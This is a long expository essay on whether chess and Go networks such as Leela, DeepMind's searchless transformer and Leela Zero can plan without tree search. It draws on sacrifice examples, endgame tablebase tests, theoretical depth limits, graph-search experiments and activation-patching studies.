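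Removing a pawn also changes the position in other ways, such as opening part of the b-file. Monroe and Chalmers could have controlled for this by removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the trap. If the probability of the move to b4 had stayed high, it would be clearer that the trap was responsible for the drop. They report only one such position, so it is also unclear how often the network reacts so well to a change.

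Their other position involves a fortress, an arrangement that lets the weaker side draw because the opponent cannot break in. A fortress can justify a very large sacrifice. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela, using search, gave up its queen to set up a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish had evaluated the position as practically won, but White's queen and rooks could not get through.

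Monroe and Chalmers studied a position that was lost for Leela by ordinary standards, but in which a single king move could reach a fortress. Their transformer gave that move a 92.8 percent probability and predicted a draw with 76.3 percent probability. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave White a seven-point advantage. Its evaluation then stayed above three points for more than 100 moves, although a three-point advantage normally leads to a win more than 99 percent of the time. The game ended in a draw.

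The network may have succeeded here by learning that fortresses tend to end in draws, and probably not by looking further ahead than Stockfish. In a fortress, the stronger side can keep making moves without making progress, so a search can go very deep and still find no draw. Its evaluation of the positions where it stops may then continue to favor the side with more material. A network trained on game results can learn how such positions usually end without representing the moves in between.

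Neither the rook position nor the fortress was a fully independent test. Leela had found both ideas while using transformers that Monroe and Chalmers had trained, and their new network had learned from games played by a closely related network. Monroe and Chalmers made success more likely by choosing positions in which a relative of the new network had already done well against Stockfish. The king walk avoids this particular problem because it comes from a game between two people.

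### What hand-picked examples can establish

A single sound sacrifice shows that a searchless network can sometimes choose a move that loses material now but brings an advantage later, but not how often it gets such choices right. The masters wrote that the DeepMind network "frequently sacrifices material", but Ruoss and colleagues did not report how many sacrifices it made or what share were sound. Two of the five sacrifices described above were unsound by Stockfish's evaluation, but these five cannot be used to estimate the network's success rate because the masters chose the games to illustrate its style.

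Examples of failure can be just as misleading. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's BT4 network on 20,000 positions with a mate in one, and it solved 99.94 percent of them, failing on about 12. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyzes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The same network assigned that move a probability of 28.8 percent and another check 35.8 percent, so its raw policy would have missed the mate. Taken alone, this position could wrongly suggest that the network cannot see one ply ahead.

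Finding several correct moves in a row is also less surprising than it may seem. Monroe and Chalmers's smaller transformer, with 6 million weights, agreed with the search's preferred move in 59 percent of ordinary test positions. A network with the same chance of finding each of the four moves in Short's king walk would find them all about 12 percent of the time, if the choices were independent. The true chance could be much lower, because king walks are unusual, or higher, because one correct king move may make the next easier to find. Monroe and Chalmers don't report how many other famous games they tried, so it is hard to tell how much luck and selection contributed.

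Counting sacrifices in whole games would give better evidence. A computer could identify every sacrifice that Ruoss and colleagues' network played in its Lichess games and use a long Stockfish search to judge which were sound. The count should also include sound sacrifices that the network missed. A network that gives up material at every opportunity will produce some brilliant games, and an annotator is most likely to choose those. Measuring how well the network distinguishes good sacrifices from bad ones therefore requires counting its unsound attempts and missed opportunities.

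## Finishing a won game without search or memory

A sound sacrifice helps only if the player can go on to win. This requires accepting the loss of material, keeping to one plan while the advantage grows, and converting that advantage into a win. A network may be able to do one of these without the others. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues could find sound sacrifices but sometimes made aimless moves in completely won positions, so the researchers had to use Stockfish to finish such games.

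A game's result doesn't separate a network's ability to sacrifice soundly from its ability to finish a won game. A network can sacrifice soundly and then draw because it fails to convert the win, so the result doesn't reflect its good judgement. When the opponent resigns, the game doesn't show whether the network could have finished it.

### How a plan can survive without memory

A network that receives only the current board can follow a plan even though it chooses every move from scratch. Suppose White can win by walking the king four squares left to support one pawn or four squares right to support another. After one step left, the left route needs three more steps and the right route needs five, so a player that prefers the shorter route will step left again without needing to remember the first step.

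This fails if the player rates both plans as equally good however far along they are. The king may then step left, right and left again, and White never gets closer to winning even though each move keeps the position winning.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proves that a player who can force a win in chess can do so without memory, using a rule that depends only on the current position and never lets a position occur twice. The proof uses the chess rule that a game is a draw if too many plies pass without a capture or a pawn move. Each winning position has a highest count of such plies, H, at which the player can still force the win. The player always chooses a move that would win even with the count at H. If that move, or the opponent's reply, is neither a capture nor a pawn move, the new position must still be winning with the count at H + 1, so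 its H is at least one higher. Because H rises with every such move, a position can't recur after a series of them. A position also can't recur after a capture or a pawn move, because no later move can undo one.

H serves the same purpose as the number of remaining steps in the king example. Computing H exactly would require solving the position, so the theorem doesn't show that a network can learn it. But the theorem does show that a player without memory needs a score that keeps changing as the win gets closer.

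### When all winning moves score the same

The training data of Ruoss and colleagues did not reliably distinguish faster wins from slower ones. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues converted all these reports to a win percentage of 100, so mate in three and mate in five got the same label. Winning positions without a forced mate can also share a label, because the networks sort win percentages into 128 equal bins, and by the paper's conversion formula a lead of about 13 pawns is enough to reach the top bin.

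In a game against a person rated 2145, the smallest network could have forced mate in three, starting with a knight check on h6. It gave a different knight check, on d6, which led to mate in five. The delay did no harm by itself, but on the next turn the network could again face several winning moves with almost equal predictions, and tiny errors in those predictions could make it switch plans.

Delay matters because each extra move is another chance to go wrong. If a player has an independent 1 percent chance of slipping on each move, it has an 82 percent chance of playing 20 moves without a slip (0.99^20), but only about a 55 percent chance of playing 60 (0.99^60). It could still win some of the other 45 percent of games, because some slips go unpunished. But a player that takes three times as long to win must be much more accurate on each move to be equally reliable.

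Ruoss and colleagues' program checked whether the network predicted a win percentage above 99 for each of its top five moves. If it did, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This could only help finish a game that was already won, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that the network can find sound sacrifices. But the program's results partly depended on search to finish won games. People often resign before this stage, which may explain part of the rating gap described earlier.

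This kind of indecision should mostly affect positions that are already won by a wide margin. In the exchange sacrifice described earlier, Black's advantage was still small enough for good moves to raise the win percentage, so the network could follow the plan one move at a time.

A shallow search may not fix the problem. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) presents SOLIS, a chess program that learned from the same Stockfish labels and searches a few plies ahead. In one game, SOLIS played Stockfish with both searching three plies. By move 50, Stockfish had only a king and two pawns left, while SOLIS had a rook, a knight and three pawns. One of those pawns was a single step from promotion with nothing in its way, but SOLIS never promoted it. Instead, it gave away the knight and moved its rook and king back and forth until the game ended in a draw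 on move 87.

A three-ply search can reach positions with a new queen. But if SOLIS already rates every position in the search as completely won, the queen barely raises the score. Hamara and colleagues list a preference for shorter forced wins as future work.

### Repeated positions

A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues can't detect the danger of such a draw because their input leaves out earlier positions. The input does include the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, which is the information the networks need for the fifty-move rule.

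A network that always plays its top move will often make the same choice when a position recurs. A losing opponent can exploit this, for example by repeating the same checks. SOLIS has this weakness. In one game against a weakened Stockfish, it reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition.

Ruoss and colleagues' program checked whether a move would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, set that move's win percentage to 50. This steers the network away from a draw when it is winning and towards one when it is losing. The check covers only the next move, so it may take effect only after an opponent has already forced the repetition.

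Leela's networks do receive the most recent positions. According to *UniMaia* (2026), which adapts them to follow written instructions, each position in the input has a marker showing whether it had occurred before. The network can therefore detect when a position comes up for the second time and choose a different move. The input doesn't include any plan behind the earlier moves.

### Leela's endgames compared with perfect play

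Endgames with few pieces allow an exact test of whether a player can keep a win, because tablebases store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela's moves with tablebases in three types of three-piece endgame and six types of four-piece endgame. They used only positions where the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

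In a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) added 830,716 positions from a difficult five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table gives the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

| Pieces | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0092 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.2306 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
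| Five (one endgame) | 1.8573 | 0.0857 | 0.0516 | 0.0278 |

In the four-piece endgames, a search of 400 simulations cut the number of mistakes from 47,581 to 714. But training made at least as much difference as search. Haque also tested a smaller network from very early in training, which made mistakes in about 10 percent of the four-piece positions without search and 0.39 percent with 1,600 simulations. The fully trained network had an error rate below 0.39 percent without any search, which is what amortised planning should achieve.

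Search removed mistakes best in positions close to mate. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the only mistakes left after 400 simulations were in positions many plies from mate. In two other four-piece endgames, a few mistakes closer to mate also remained.

The raw policy's mistakes were instead most common at distances from mate that few tablebase positions share, even when those distances were short. A network that calculated each line step by step should have more trouble as mate gets further away, so this pattern fits better with learning from familiar examples. The evidence is tentative because Haque and colleagues did not count how often such positions came up in Leela's training games.

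Search corrects a policy network's bad choice when the value network evaluates the resulting positions accurately. In one position with a queen on each side, the policy network gave a drawing move a probability of 10.7 percent and a winning move 9.7 percent. The value network rated the position at 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

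A poor value estimate can make search choose a worse move than the raw policy. In a position with a king and one pawn on each side, the raw policy correctly advanced the pawn. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws, because the value network slightly overrated it. The search settled on the pawn move only at about 2,700 simulations, after it had reached positions where both pawns had promoted and the win was clear. In a five-piece position, the raw policy again found a winning move, but the search chose drawing moves until it had run more than 80,000 simulations.

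The raw policy also chose a winning move in the longest win of the five-piece endgame, where mate takes 131 plies. The player was in check and had only four legal moves, two of which win, so this choice is not evidence that the policy looked that far ahead.

### Keeping a win and finishing it

The tablebase error rates are averages over all tested positions, many of which would rarely come up in a game, so they only roughly indicate how often Leela would spoil a win. In the won five-piece positions, the raw policy made a mistake 1.14 percent of the time. If mistakes were independent, it would get through 60 moves without one only about half the time. With 400 simulations, the error rate was 0.04 percent, and the chance of getting through 60 moves without a mistake would be about 98 percent.

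The study also provides little evidence about whether Leela makes progress. A player could move back and forth for 50 moves without making a "mistake" by this definition, and the opponent could then claim a draw. Haque and colleagues left the question of how often this would happen to future work.

Miłosz and colleagues came closer to testing the finish by running BT4's raw policy on positions with forced mates of different lengths. They counted a position as solved only if every move preserved the mate. The network solved 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent of mates in three, 77.2 percent of mates in four and 58.0 percent of mates in five. If the last four moves of a mate in five are about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network gets the first move right about 75 percent of the time. The risk of error on each move therefore shrinks considerably as mate gets closer.

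A network that misses a forced mate often still has a winning position, so it may get another chance. Miłosz and colleagues consider BT4 good at converting decided positions, though they did not measure this separately. Whether the network finds the mate also depends on how a program chooses moves from its probabilities. In one endgame, BT4 gave the only mating move a probability of 68.7 percent and a harmless check 26.6 percent. A raw policy plays the most probable move, so it would always play the mate here, but a player that sampled moves from these probabilities would miss it almost a third of the time.

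### Predicting how many moves remain

AlphaZero's training has no direct reward for finishing quickly. A commenter in the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* points out that a win is worth one point however long it takes, and that Leela would learn to checkmate sooner if faster wins scored more. In the 2020 Leela user discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, Dietrich Kappe replied that the program's endgame results were already good and that only the "aesthetics" were not. Kappe mentioned handing the endgame to a conventional search program as one option.

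Another was a new output that Leela's developers had added to the network to predict how many plies remain in the game. *UniMaia* explains that this output helps the tree search when a position is clearly won or lost and many moves have almost the same value. The search can then favor shorter wins and longer losses, which reduces aimless shuffling. In the king example, this restores the difference between a plan that needs three more steps and one that needs five.

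The remedy works through the search, so it does not directly help a raw policy. Sandmann and colleagues note that the T82 network also has this output, but its raw policy does not use it. The raw policy could still benefit indirectly if it trains on the visit shares of a search that favours shorter wins. A value-maximising player could use the prediction more directly. When several moves are almost certain to win, it could choose the one with the fewest predicted plies remaining.

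Ruoss and colleagues could also have prevented ties between forced mates in their training data. Stockfish had already supplied the number of moves to each mate, so they could have lowered the label slightly for every extra move and used finer bins near 100 percent. The network's failure to settle on one mate is therefore weak evidence that it cannot plan, because its training labels scored faster and slower mates the same.

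## How far a single pass can calculate

Better training labels could teach a network to prefer the faster of two wins, but they would not let it calculate for longer. A policy network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. A 15-layer network therefore does 15 rounds of computation for every position, however difficult the position is. A tree search can keep running the network on new positions until its time runs out.

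### What theory rules out

Computer scientists study this kind of limit by asking what a fixed design can compute as its input grows. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. The circuit for a larger input can have more gates, within limits, but not more layers.

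A transformer processes all parts of its input at once, which makes it fast to train. This design suits work that splits into parallel parts, but work in which each step depends on the result of the previous one requires more layers.

To apply this to games, theorists define them on boards of any size. Deciding whether a player can force a win in chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Deciding whether a ladder (a long forced sequence, explained below) works in Go is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Problems in the version of TC⁰ that Merrill and Sabharwal use need only a logarithmic amount of memory, which, by long-standing theorems, is too little for either task.

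Therefore, no fixed-depth transformer can judge every chess position, or every Go ladder, on boards of every size. This conclusion doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture, unlike some of Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples, such as their claim that these transformers can't solve every system of linear equations.

Making the network wider or more precise doesn't remove the limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that the limit remains even if the width grows polynomially with the input, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that it also holds at far higher numerical precision than any practical network uses. More rounds of computation could help, which is why some networks, like the Sokoban-playing agents discussed later, apply the same layers repeatedly.

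### Why this does not settle chess

Real chess has only one board size and a finite number of positions, so a shallow circuit could in principle store the best move for each position and play perfectly. The table would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries, so nobody could build it, but because it could exist in principle, the theorem can't rule out perfect play without search on an 8 × 8 board. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about their own results, which apply only to large enough inputs. The theorem doesn't establish how large a network would have to be, which is what matters for chess.

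The theorem also concerns exact answers in every possible position. The positions that make generalised chess hard are elaborate constructions, whereas a strong player only needs good moves in the positions that come up in games.

A network could look ahead more plies than it has layers by joining short lines of play into longer ones. If one layer has worked out where every two-step line leads, the next can join pairs of them into four-step lines, and the one after that can reach eight steps. In this way, L layers could cover 2^L steps. Each layer works on the whole board at once, so it could also follow several lines in parallel.

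Doubling works best when every reply is forced. If both players have real choices, the network has to track alternatives that multiply with every ply. A long forced line could therefore be easier for a shallow network than a short line with many branches. Only experiments on the internal values of Leela's network can establish how far ahead it looks.

### More layers with the same number of weights

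Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training five small networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers, making the layers narrower as they added more. The table shows the share of 1,000 puzzles each network solved and how often it chose Stockfish's preferred move in ordinary test positions.

| Layers | Puzzles solved (%) | Stockfish's move chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
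| 2 | 54.7 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| 16 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| 32 | 79.5 | 61.2 |

The eight-layer network solved far more puzzles than the two-layer one, but adding more layers after that made little difference. With 1,000 puzzles, each score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the scores of the last three networks are too close to separate. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one on both measures, and Ruoss and colleagues don't explain why. A bad training run seems more likely than a real disadvantage of having four layers.

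Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so that a deeper network can carry the search further. The puzzle results give this some support. Going from two layers to eight raised the puzzle score by 25 points, but raised the rate of choosing Stockfish's move by only 9. This is partly because a puzzle usually requires several correct moves. If every puzzle required two, the scores would correspond to about 74 and 89 percent per move, still a gain of 15 points. However, extra layers also help a network recognize more complicated patterns, which could help more in puzzles than in quiet positions.

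The plateau after eight layers is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the puzzles need no deeper calculation, or that the networks didn't learn to use the extra layers. The design could also explain it, because the 32-layer network had less room to store information at each layer. Testing the same networks on forced mates of increasing length would help separate these explanations. If depth limits calculation, the extra layers should help most with the longest mates.

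### Learning to search a graph

A network can have enough layers for a calculation and still fail to learn it. Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, using graphs made of points joined by one-way links. The network received a list of the links, a starting point and a goal, and had to choose the first step of a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the network had to look to distinguish the right path from the dead ends.

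The training examples made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, looking one or two steps ahead was usually enough, and a six-layer network trained on these graphs did badly on longer searches. Another network of the same design was almost always right after training on graphs in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common.

When Saparov and colleagues trained such a network only on distances of up to 12 steps, it could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Six layers of doubling could in theory cover 64 steps, so the number of layers did not cause this limit. The network had learned a method that worked for distances about as long as its training required.

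The researchers then traced how information moved through the trained networks on 2,000 graphs. For each point, the network stored a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, which could double their size. The network did this for all the points at once, including those on dead ends. This is good evidence that a single pass can do something very close to a search, at least when the graph is small.

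Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks learned the task no more reliably than smaller ones. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still struggled with larger graphs. All these networks were tiny compared with current language models, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

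*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for such failures. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. Training on graphs within this limit teaches the network the general method, while larger graphs push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. When the researchers removed those larger graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact method.

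If games work in the same way, very difficult positions in the training data could encourage a network to learn shortcuts. The labels for such positions may depend on a search far deeper than the network can reproduce, so a rule of thumb may be the best it can do. This is a conjecture, because Ye and colleagues did not study games.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learn connectivity well on simple grids but struggle with graphs made of many separate chains. Larger models helped more on the grids than on the chains, so scaling may help with some search problems even though it failed in the experiments of Saparov and colleagues.

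Chess is harder than these tasks in that a chess network receives only one position and has to work out which positions can follow, whereas the graph networks receive every link in their input. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 27,000 three-ply lines. A network could hardly store them all, so it would need some way to pick out a few promising ones, most likely learned patterns.

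### How much training replaces a search

In the expert iteration experiment described earlier, one pass through a trained network matched a fairly weak search in Hex. Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex more generally in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes (positions in the search tree).

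Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a program to use about 15 times less compute during play and keep the same rating. As a formula,

log₁₀(play compute) ≈ constant − 1.2 × log₁₀(training compute).

The relationship held down to a search of one node, which evaluates only the current position and is in effect the raw policy. At this rate, replacing a 64-node search with a single pass through a network of the same size would take about 34 times as much training.

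The rate compares multiples, not absolute amounts. One of Jones's small networks needs about 500,000 operations per pass, or 32 million for a 64-node search. The largest training runs on the 9 × 9 board used about 10¹⁷ operations. Increasing training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations to save around 30 million per move would reduce total computation only after about three billion moves. According to Jones, the amounts differ because a search has to improve the choice in just one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might arise.

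Hex also shows why the theoretical limits don't settle play on a small board. Like the Go ladder, Hex is PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size. Yet Jones found that a network with two main layers, helped by a small search, could play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board. The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, a 13 × 13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9 × 9 board. In practice, the limit may appear as a rapid rise in training compute rather than a board size at which the method suddenly stops working.

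Only part of this result has been replicated. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. The same paper cites only Jones for the exchange rate between training and search. Applying the rate of 10 to 15 to chess or Go would require new measurements.

In Go, a well-trained network still gained a lot from more search. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) described an open-source version of AlphaZero that beat four leading professionals by a combined 20–0. Doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo points even to the final network. The gain was larger for White than for Black, whose gain almost disappeared at the largest searches.

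Because all these comparisons are based on ratings, they could hide a weakness in particular kinds of position, most likely in long forced lines.

### The Go ladder

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and capture a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one adjacent empty point. The defender places a stone there, which gives the group two, and the attacker fills one of them. This exchange repeats, and the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board.

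If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures the whole group. If it first runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes and the attacker's position is usually ruined. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum post testing the Go program Leela Zero, xela says a ladder across the whole board takes about 60 plies.

A ladder in Go poses the same problem as the knight sacrifice with a bishop guarding h4. Two positions can have identical stones near the start of the ladder, but the attack works in only one of them because of a single stone on the far side of the board.

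Ladders are PSPACE-complete because other stones along the path can give the players choices. A simple ladder gives them almost no choices, so a network can check whose stone the diagonal meets first instead of following all 60 plies. In Leela Zero, which copies AlphaGo Zero's design, information can travel two points in each block of layers, so nine blocks can carry it from one edge of the board to the other.

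Tian and colleagues tested their 20-block network on ladders from 100 games that an earlier version of their program had played on an online server. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections. The quality of the network's play in these positions fluctuated during training, and it still made mistakes near the end, after millions of games of self-play. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally improved its play but did not eliminate the mistakes.

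Tian and colleagues always used search in this test, so it doesn't measure the raw policy, but it shows that neither the network nor a fairly large search reliably made up for the other's mistakes. The team's own account, Facebook AI (2019), explains why a search might have trouble. If the search picks each correct move with a probability of, say, 95 percent, it has only about a 5 percent chance of picking all 60 in a row. The team also thought the network probably needed extra training for each additional length of ladder, and so had not learned a general rule. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still mentions these errors as a flaw of programs like AlphaZero, but it relies on the 2019 result.

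xela compared seven Leela Zero networks on a working ladder and a broken one. The local stones were the same, but the distant stones had opposite colors. The table gives the probability that each network's raw policy assigned to starting the ladder.

| Network | Blocks | Working ladder (%) | Broken ladder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28 | 29 |
| 57 | 5 | 54 | 57 |
| 91 | 6 | 53 | 54 |
| 116 | 10 | 50 | 47 |
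| 157 | 15 | 88 | 93 |
| 173 | 20 | 78 | 82 |
| 258 | 40 | 97 | 3 |

The first six networks gave the ladder nearly the same probability whether or not it worked, which is what recall of a local pattern would produce. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions. The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks had enough layers to carry information across the board, so distance can't explain their failure. The comparison uses only one pair of positions, and it doesn't separate depth from training because the largest network had also trained for longer.

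With 2,000 simulations, the 5- and 6-block networks avoided the broken ladder, but the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks still started it. The 10-block network's search spent only 34 simulations on the defender's attempt to escape. It followed the ladder part of the way, wrongly evaluated the position as winning for the attacker, and went back to other moves. The smaller networks had a less selective policy, so their searches spent enough simulations on the escape to find that it worked.

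The larger networks didn't solve the problem completely. Another player in the same discussion tried network 266 in a position where Black had just broken the ladder with a distant stone. White's reply didn't restore the ladder, and in 1.3 million simulations the search tried Black's escape only three times. When the player made the escape move on the board, the program's estimate of White's chances fell within about 2,000 simulations. The search had missed the danger earlier because the policy network almost never directed it to that move.

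Activation patching shows in more detail how a 40-block Leela Zero network evaluates ladders. The technique replaces one of a network's internal values with its value from a slightly different input, to measure how much the output depends on it. One such experiment used 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The raw policy typically gave the next ladder move a probability of about 40 percent without the breaker and about 3 percent with it.

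Much of this difference passed through a single channel, one of the 256 grids of numbers that each block computes. Copying this channel's values in the first five blocks from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one produced 80 percent of the drop in log probability. This changed only 1,805 of about 3.7 million numbers. The next most important channel produced 16 percent of the drop.

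The channel probably detects a stone on the diagonal and doesn't seem to follow the ladder move by move. When a change to the local stones removed the ladder, the channel's values stayed almost the same, although the policy's choice of move changed completely. Later layers probably combine the channel's output with the local pattern. The network can therefore take account of a capture or escape dozens of plies away without representing the moves in between.

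This weakens the near-copy test proposed earlier for chess puzzles, because a network could pass it with a learned shortcut of this kind. Unfamiliar cases can expose such a shortcut. The Leela Zero network was much worse at judging ladders when the opening part of the staircase was shorter or longer than usual, even though the same rule decides who wins.

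## Evidence that Leela's network computes its own later moves

In the Go experiment, patching traced the outcome of a long ladder to a channel that probably just detects a distant stone. Jenner and colleagues used patching on Leela's chess network and found something closer to looking ahead. In many difficult puzzles, the network's choice of first move depends on information stored at the square where its second move will land. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, that square is h4, where White's rook gives mate after a pawn takes the knight.

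### One token for each square

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. T82's tokens are the 64 squares of the chessboard, and it represents each one with 768 numbers. Each layer first passes information between squares, then processes each square separately.

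The network scores a move using only the final numbers on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square). For the knight move, these are the knight's starting square and g6. Anything the network computes about the rook on h4 can raise that move's score only if some layer carries it to one of those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

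T82 normally receives the eight most recent positions. Changing the older ones sometimes altered its output a lot, and the researchers could not explain why, so they trained it further until it behaved the same without the older positions. The adjusted network was as strong as the original. It receives only the current board, so it can't infer a plan from earlier moves.

### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

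The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. To remove puzzles that simple patterns can solve, they dropped a puzzle if Little Demon 2, a weak Leela network with only 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent.

They also required T82 to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 percent. When T82 fails a puzzle, it might be following any of many wrong lines, and the researchers would not know which to look for. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50 percent, because an obvious reply leaves only one continuation to test for.

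In an online post about the study, Jenner and colleagues say their first results, on ordinary puzzles, were noisy and often small. The results became much clearer once they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the resulting averages describe a small, deliberately chosen set of positions.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching compares each puzzle with a slightly altered copy in which the solution fails. In the g6 example, the copy differs only on h6. That square lies between h4 and the black king on h8 and has to be empty for the mate to work, so the change must be an added pawn. The pawn blocks the rook's check, and White gives up the knight for nothing.

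The researchers' program made such copies automatically by generating a few hundred variants of each puzzle, each with a pawn added, a pawn removed or another piece moved. It kept the variants that pushed T82's probability for the old solution below 10 percent but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it. From these, it picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The added pawn therefore matters for a reason that the weak network does not detect.

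This resembles the near-copy test proposed earlier for chess puzzles, but T82 passes it here only because the program selected copies that changed T82's choice. The experiment was meant to find where in the network the difference between the two positions matters.

The researchers ran T82 on the altered copy and saved its internal values. They then ran it on the original puzzle, but at one layer they replaced the 768 numbers for a single square with the saved ones and let the remaining layers run as usual. If this made T82 less likely to choose the correct move, the square must have held information at that layer that the network needed and the alteration had changed.

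The effect size is the drop in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. A drop of 1.88 lowers p from 50 to 13 percent, or from 90 to 58 percent.

In the g6 puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, patching h4 in the middle layers and patching g6 in the late layers. The effects of patching h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two inputs differ only on h6 and the final numbers on g6 feed directly into the score of the knight move. But much of the information about the blocked file seems to have passed through h4, the square where the rook would give mate. Any square in a transformer can draw on any other, so g6 could have received this information straight from h6.

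The pattern also held on average across the puzzles. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the third ply's target square lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88. The researchers compared this with the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first ply's target. The average effect there was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 37 percent. This comparison is demanding because the hypothesis was about one square, fixed in advance, while the comparison square was the most important of 61, chosen afterwards for each puzzle.

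The squares of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. That is odd if the network plays through the line in order, since Black's capture on g6 opens the file for the rook. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse, because White would be at least as well off if Black did not take the knight. They don't know why the network mainly uses the square where a piece lands and not the one it leaves.

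### A single link between two moves

If information about the rook's move sits on h4 in the middle layers and matters on g6 later, something has to carry it across. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Each head works out, for every square, how much to draw from each of the 64 squares, and then mixes in information from them in those proportions. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the proportion that square i draws from square j is

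a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ + sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ + sᵢₘ).

The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are lists of 32 numbers that the head computes from the values on the two squares. The proportion is large when the two lists match well. The extra term s, which is peculiar to Leela's networks, is computed from the whole board. T82 has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in total. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these proportions, called attention entries.

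The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other. They then noticed that this head's attention weight from the first ply's target square to the third ply's target square was often large. In the g6 puzzle, this is the weight from g6 to h4. The weight between the two target squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8 percent of puzzles.

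To test whether the entry mattered, they set it to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. Removing this one entry can change the network's choice even though the network has about 1.5 million attention entries.

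The position of L12H12 also fits the patching results. The third ply's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first ply's target square dominates after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it carries information about a later move back to the square of an earlier one.

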